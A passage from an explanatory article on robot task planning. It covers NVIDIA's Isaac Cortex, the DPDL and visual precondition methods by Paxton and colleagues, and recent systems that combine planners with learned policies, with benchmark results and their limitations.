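Later tests compared this line of work with other methods. In *HandoverSim* (2022), a simulated benchmark, a system by Yang and colleagues succeeded in 64.6% of handovers and touched the person in 17.4%, against 62.5% and 27.8% for a conventional motion planner. *Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) reports that a learned policy succeeded significantly more often than both on the same benchmark, when the person holds still before the robot starts to move. These tests compared complete systems, so they can't show how much of the difference is due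 to the task plan.

### Isaac Cortex and the uninterrupted grasp

NVIDIA also turned the method into Isaac Cortex, a framework that other people could use to program robots in Isaac Sim. Nathan Ratliff, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, presented it at the company's GTC conference in 2022. According to NVIDIA's *Isaac Cortex*, the program went through six stages 60 times a second. It processed the camera data, updated a simulated copy of the world, worked out the logical state, decided what to do, passed a command to a policy and sent the resulting motion to the robot. The simulated copy served as the robot's belief about the world, and a developer could run it alone, with a second simulation that stood in for reality, or with a physical robot.

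An RLDS was one component of a larger structure called a decider network. In the block-stacking demonstration, under a simple rule at the top of the network, the robot goes home if the tower is finished, picks up a block if its gripper is empty, and otherwise places the block it is holding. "Pick" and "place" are each an RLDS. A separate decision selects the next block, and if the tower is in the wrong order, the robot starts taking it down.

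Cortex and both handover systems suspend their constant checking during the final grasp. In the first handover system, the grasp is the only action that runs without checks, because the gripper may hide the block from the camera. In the second, the robot stops tracking the object 10 centimeters from the planned grasp, moves in, pushes slightly into the object and closes its fingers, on the assumption that the person will adapt. In Cortex's block-stacking tutorial, the exception is the locked pick step, which NVIDIA calls a "blind behavior".

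So these systems recover from a bad grasp after it has happened. The first handover program checks whether the fingers closed completely, and a monitor in Cortex keeps testing whether the block is in the gripper. This is a sensible compromise for blocks on a table, since a failed grasp wastes only a second or two. It is riskier around people. The researchers partly attribute the trouble in the distracted round to users moving their hands unintentionally, and the robot can't respond to such a movement during an uninterrupted grasp.

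NVIDIA has since dropped Cortex. In *Cortex*, an introduction to the tutorials, NVIDIA marked it as deprecated as of Isaac Sim 4.0 and wrote that future versions would be independent of the simulator. A later notice, in NVIDIA's *[isaacsim.cortex.framework] Omni Isaac Cortex*, dates the deprecation to version 6.0 and offers no direct replacement. NVIDIA's *Release notes* for version 6.2, from autumn 2026, list Cortex as removed from the software and its documentation. None of these notices gives a reason, so the removal isn't evidence that the method worked badly.

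NVIDIA advises Cortex users to rewrite their programs as state machines, behavior trees or task planners, and to keep the original decision priorities as tests for the new program. Its own package for coordinating manipulation tasks, described in *isaac_manipulator_orchestration*, uses behavior trees for sequencing and error recovery.

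## Learning the plan's conditions from camera images

An RLDS can choose the right step only if the robot knows which predicates, such as "the can is in the drawer", are true. Working this out from sensor data, such as camera images, is called grounding. In the 2019 kitchen, the robot first located the can with PoseCNN, a neural network that estimates the position and orientation of known objects. It then applied hand-written geometric tests to check, for example, whether its fingers surrounded the can. A small error in the estimated position can make such a test give the wrong answer, and the estimate is least reliable when something hides much of the can from the camera.

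In *Transferable Task Execution from Pixels through Deep Planning Domain Learning*, Kase, Paxton and colleagues (2020) trained a network to predict the truth values directly from images. They designed their method, Deep Planning Domain Learning (DPDL), for tasks the robot has never practiced. A symbolic planner can put familiar steps in a new order, but it needs to know the logical state. A policy learned from images doesn't need that state, but it usually works only on the tasks in its training data. DPDL learns to recognize the logical state and move the arm, and uses a planner to order the steps.

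### Two networks and a planner

The true state of the world at time *t*, s<sub>t</sub>, determines the logical state L(s<sub>t</sub>), but the robot never observes s<sub>t</sub>. It observes x<sub>t</sub>, which consists of a color image from a camera in the room and the positions of the arm's joints and gripper. Kase and colleagues therefore train a network *f* so that

f(x<sub>t−2</sub>, x<sub>t−1</sub>, x<sub>t</sub>) ≈ L(s<sub>t</sub>)

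The network compresses the three observations into a list of numbers and uses it to predict whether each of 42 predicates is true, such as "gripper is open" and "sugar box is over drawer". During training it also produces a depth image, which gives the distance to the surface at each pixel, and a segmentation image, which gives the object each pixel belongs to. The robot doesn't need these images to choose a step, but the network has to learn where things are and which object is which to produce them, and most of the predicates depend on that.

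Training minimizes a weighted sum of errors:

10 × predicates + 1 × depth + 0.1 × segmentation + 0.000001 × regularization

The last term keeps the compressed numbers close to a standard bell-curve distribution. The weights don't directly show how much each part matters, because the errors have different scales.

Given a goal, the planner puts the necessary operators in order and adds the implicit conditions. The 21 operators include "cage handle", "pull drawer" and "lift object". At each step, the first network predicts the predicates and the RLDS rule picks the operator. A second network takes that operator and the recent images and joint positions, and outputs the joint positions the arm should have when the operator ends.

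The researchers trained both networks on simulated runs of a policy they had written by hand. Five times a second, the software recorded the images, the arm's position, the current operator and the true value of every predicate, which was available because the simulator tracks the position of every object. The runs covered putting away a can of Spam and putting away a sugar box, with extra examples of opening the drawer and picking things up. No run included putting away both objects.

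People still had to choose the predicates, define the operators and write the policy that the second network imitated, but DPDL removes the need for accurate object positions at run time.

Learning the conditions from images also means that the logical state is correct only with some probability. If each of 42 predicates were right 99% of the time, independently of the others, all of them would be right only about two thirds of the time. The RLDS loop can tolerate many of these errors, partly because it tests only the conditions of the operators in the plan. Kase and colleagues report how often the tasks succeeded but not how often the predicates were right, so we can't tell how many errors the loop had to tolerate.

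Three images recorded at five per second also span less than half a second, so they can't show whether the drawer contains a can once it has been shut for longer than that. The belief-based planner Paxton worked on with Garrett keeps track of hidden objects, but DPDL has no such memory. Many newer systems have the same limitation. In December 2025, RoboPapers, a podcast Paxton co-hosts, introduced an episode on memory by noting that most robot policies still choose actions using only current observations.

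### Which network limited DPDL

Kase and colleagues tested each task in 20 random simulated environments. To find out which network caused the failures, they also replaced one network at a time with perfect information from the simulator.

| Task | Learned predicates, ideal motion | True predicates, learned motion | DPDL | PoseCNN | Single network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open drawer | 95% | 75% | 70% | not tested | 0% |
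| Pick up Spam | 100% | 100% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| Pick up sugar | 100% | 100% | 95% | 40% | 45% |
| Put away Spam | 100% | 95% | 90% | 25% | 0% |
| Put away sugar | 95% | 80% | 85% | 25% | 0% |

In the first two columns of results, the robot almost never failed with learned predicates and ideal motion, but it failed to open the drawer a quarter of the time with true predicates and learned motion. So reading the scene was easier than moving correctly, at least in the simulated kitchen where the network had trained. The smaller differences mean little with 20 trials per task. For example, DPDL appears to do better at putting away a sugar box than at opening the drawer, which is normally the first part of that job.

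The PoseCNN system used the older two-stage method and failed when its position estimates were slightly off or something hid the object, even though the researchers gave it the true position of the drawer handle. But PoseCNN had been trained on a much more varied set of synthetic images, while DPDL had been trained in the kitchen used for the test. The researchers also trained a position estimator on DPDL's own data, and it did even worse, opening the drawer every time but never picking up an object. This second comparison is better evidence for predicting predicates directly, although bad position estimates may have spoiled the robot's movements as well as its truth values.

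The single network was an end-to-end policy, trained to map sensor data directly to motion with no explicit plan. It had the same design as DPDL's motion network, except that its input did not specify which operator to carry out. It picked up objects about half the time and never completed a task, probably because an arm beside the drawer handle looks much the same whether it is about to open the drawer or has just let go. The result shows that specifying the operator helps a small network trained on limited data, but it is weak evidence about the much larger end-to-end policies that came later.

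In another test, the researchers suddenly moved the Spam can to a random place on the counter as the fingers were closing in on it. Neither system had been trained on this. DPDL picked up the can in 85% of 20 trials, compared with 90% undisturbed, while the single network dropped from 50% to 30%. After the can moves, "approach" becomes the right operator again, and the motion network can already carry it out from many starting positions.

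Kase and colleagues also had DPDL put away the sugar box and then the Spam can, the combination missing from the training data. During the run they shut the drawer and moved the sugar box back to the counter, and the robot recovered. They give no success rate for this test, although it is the closest to the paper's main aim. They ran all the experiments in simulation.

### Block stacking with and without recovery

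Mukherjee, Paxton and colleagues (2020), in *Reactive Long Horizon Task Execution via Visual Skill and Precondition Models*, applied the approach to a real robot. They criticized DPDL for putting every movement into a single network, which makes new skills hard to add, and for not learning to recognize when a step has finished. In their system, each learned skill has one network for motion and another that estimates whether the skill is complete.

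The task was to build a tower of four colored blocks. The robot learned to grasp a block from the table, grasp one from a tower, and stack one block on another. The researchers wrote three other skills by hand, including "pull", which drags a distant block back within reach. The robot also learned three predicates, and the researchers wrote two by hand.

The networks take 3D points from a depth camera rather than color images. The software marks the points that belong to the relevant blocks, so the same network can test "red is on green" or "blue is on yellow". Simulated depth data also tends to resemble real data more closely than simulated color does. A motion planner with perfect knowledge of the scene generated the training examples by controlling 64 simulated robots at once, producing 15,000 stacking attempts in three hours. Random errors in the simulated camera's position prepared the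 networks for a real camera that is slightly out of place.

The robot checks its plan less often than an RLDS does. It runs each skill until the completion network indicates that the skill has finished, and only then tests the conditions of the next one. If they don't hold, it goes back through the plan to the nearest earlier skill that can start. The researchers allowed up to five retries of each skill. If the retries run out, or no skill in the plan can start, the robot makes a new plan, up to five times.

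Mukherjee and colleagues ran the system with no recovery, with retries only, and with both retries and replanning. In the reordering task, the robot had to take a finished tower apart and rebuild it in a different order.

| | No recovery | Retries | Retries and replanning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking, simulated (250 trials) | 91.6% | 95.6% | 98.0% |
| Reordering, simulated (250 trials) | 84.0% | 89.2% | 96.0% |
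| Stacking, real robot (10 trials) | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 8 of 10 |

This experiment isolates the effect of recovery better than any other in Paxton's work on these plans. The skills, predicates and camera stayed the same, and the only change was whether the robot could retry and replan. DPDL and the single network it was compared with differed in their networks' inputs as well as in how they reacted. If recovery made no difference, a gap at least as wide as one success versus eight would occur in fewer than one in a hundred such experiments.

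The table also shows why recovery matters more on a real robot. Building a four-block tower takes six skills in a row, three grasps and three placements. The results without recovery imply that each skill worked about 98.5% of the time in simulation but only about 68% of the time in reality, though the second figure is rough because it comes from one success in ten attempts. The motion networks lost much of their precision in the real world, but the predicates still worked well enough to catch many of the resulting mistakes. The researchers had expected this, because a yes-or-no judgment can still be correct when there is enough noise to ruin a precise movement.

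Five retries at those rates should complete the tower more than nine times in ten if failures are independent and leave the blocks where the robot can try again. With retries alone, the robot completed it six times in ten. Some failures made the next attempt harder or impossible, as when a half-built tower toppled and a block rolled out of reach. Repeating a step can't fix that, but the robot can make a new plan that includes "pull".

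Ten trials are too few to show that replanning improves on retries, since the difference between six successes and eight could easily be due to chance. Reordering in simulation provides better evidence, with replanning cutting failures from 27 to 10 in 250 trials.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that higher limits on retries and replans could raise the success rate further. That would help with chance failures, but probably not with the most common failure on the real robot, in which blocks fell too far away even for "pull".

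### Plans and learned policies in 2025 and 2026

Vision-language models, large networks that take both images and text, can now do some of the work that people did by hand in both 2020 systems. RoboPapers' *From Pixels to Predicates* presents a method in which such a model generates many candidate predicates and uses camera images to determine whether each is true. An algorithm then keeps a small set that is useful for planning. Jung, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Spatially Grounded Long-Horizon Task Planning in the Wild*, tested whether these models can identify the right actions and where in an image each should happen. They found that this grounding remains a major bottleneck, especially in long tasks.

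Explicit planning can still beat a large end-to-end policy. *TiPToP* (Shen, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) combines pretrained vision models with a task and motion planner and uses no robot training data. It succeeded in 98 of 165 trials, against 55 for π0.5-DROID, a version of Physical Intelligence's π0.5 policy trained further on 350 hours of demonstrations. On tasks with several steps, TiPToP succeeded in 23 of 40 trials and π0.5-DROID in 6. The margin depends on which policy TiPToP is compared with, though. On a separate simulated benchmark, TiPToP scored 46.1% and π0.5-DROID 13.6%, but another learned policy reached 41.3%, and one trained on data from the benchmark's simulators reached about 60%.

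TiPToP also has the weakness RLDS was designed to remove. It looks at the scene once, makes a plan and carries it out open-loop. On one task that required retrying slipped grasps, it succeeded in one of five trials, while π0.5-DROID succeeded in all five. The end-to-end policy had learned to try again without any list of conditions. According to Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task*, Physical Intelligence is now going beyond imitation by using reinforcement learning on its robots' experience. This could teach a policy to recover from mistakes that rarely appear in human demonstrations.

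So far, π0.5 is much better at retrying a missed grasp than at detecting that it has picked up the wrong object. *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to supervise π0.5. Every five seconds, the model assesses the scene and selects whether to let the policy continue, move on to the next subgoal or intervene. It can interrupt the policy, give it a new instruction or use a separate grasping program. In simulation, the combined system recovered in 38 of the 70 trials in which something went wrong, while π0.5 alone recovered in 11 of 86. On a real arm, the combined system completed 42.9% of trials, compared with 14.3% for π0.5.

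The supervising models' most common error was misjudging whether a subgoal was complete, which is the grounding problem again. The system also reacts slowly, since a single answer from the supervising model can take one to five seconds, while an RLDS checks its conditions at least ten times a second. Even so, combining the two approaches looks more promising than choosing between them. *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies* (2026) also found that a well-designed combination of planner and learned policy beats the policy alone. William Shen, who co-led TiPToP, told MIT that his team doesn't see planning and learning as competing.

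Paxton has turned to the question of how to get the data that large policies need. In *How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?*, a post on his blog It Can Think, he estimates that one robot would need about 70,000 years to collect as much useful data as was used to train the language model Llama 2. He thinks 1,000 robots, together with simulation and videos of people, could provide enough data in a few years for roughly a billion dollars. He doesn't mind if some of it comes from robots running conventional controllers, the source of DPDL's training data.

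This is a change of emphasis, with little sign that he has turned against explicit plans. The post doesn't discuss whether a "robot GPT" would need a planner above it. On his personal page, which predates his current job, Paxton says he is interested in helping robots do complex tasks through "a combination of learning and planning".
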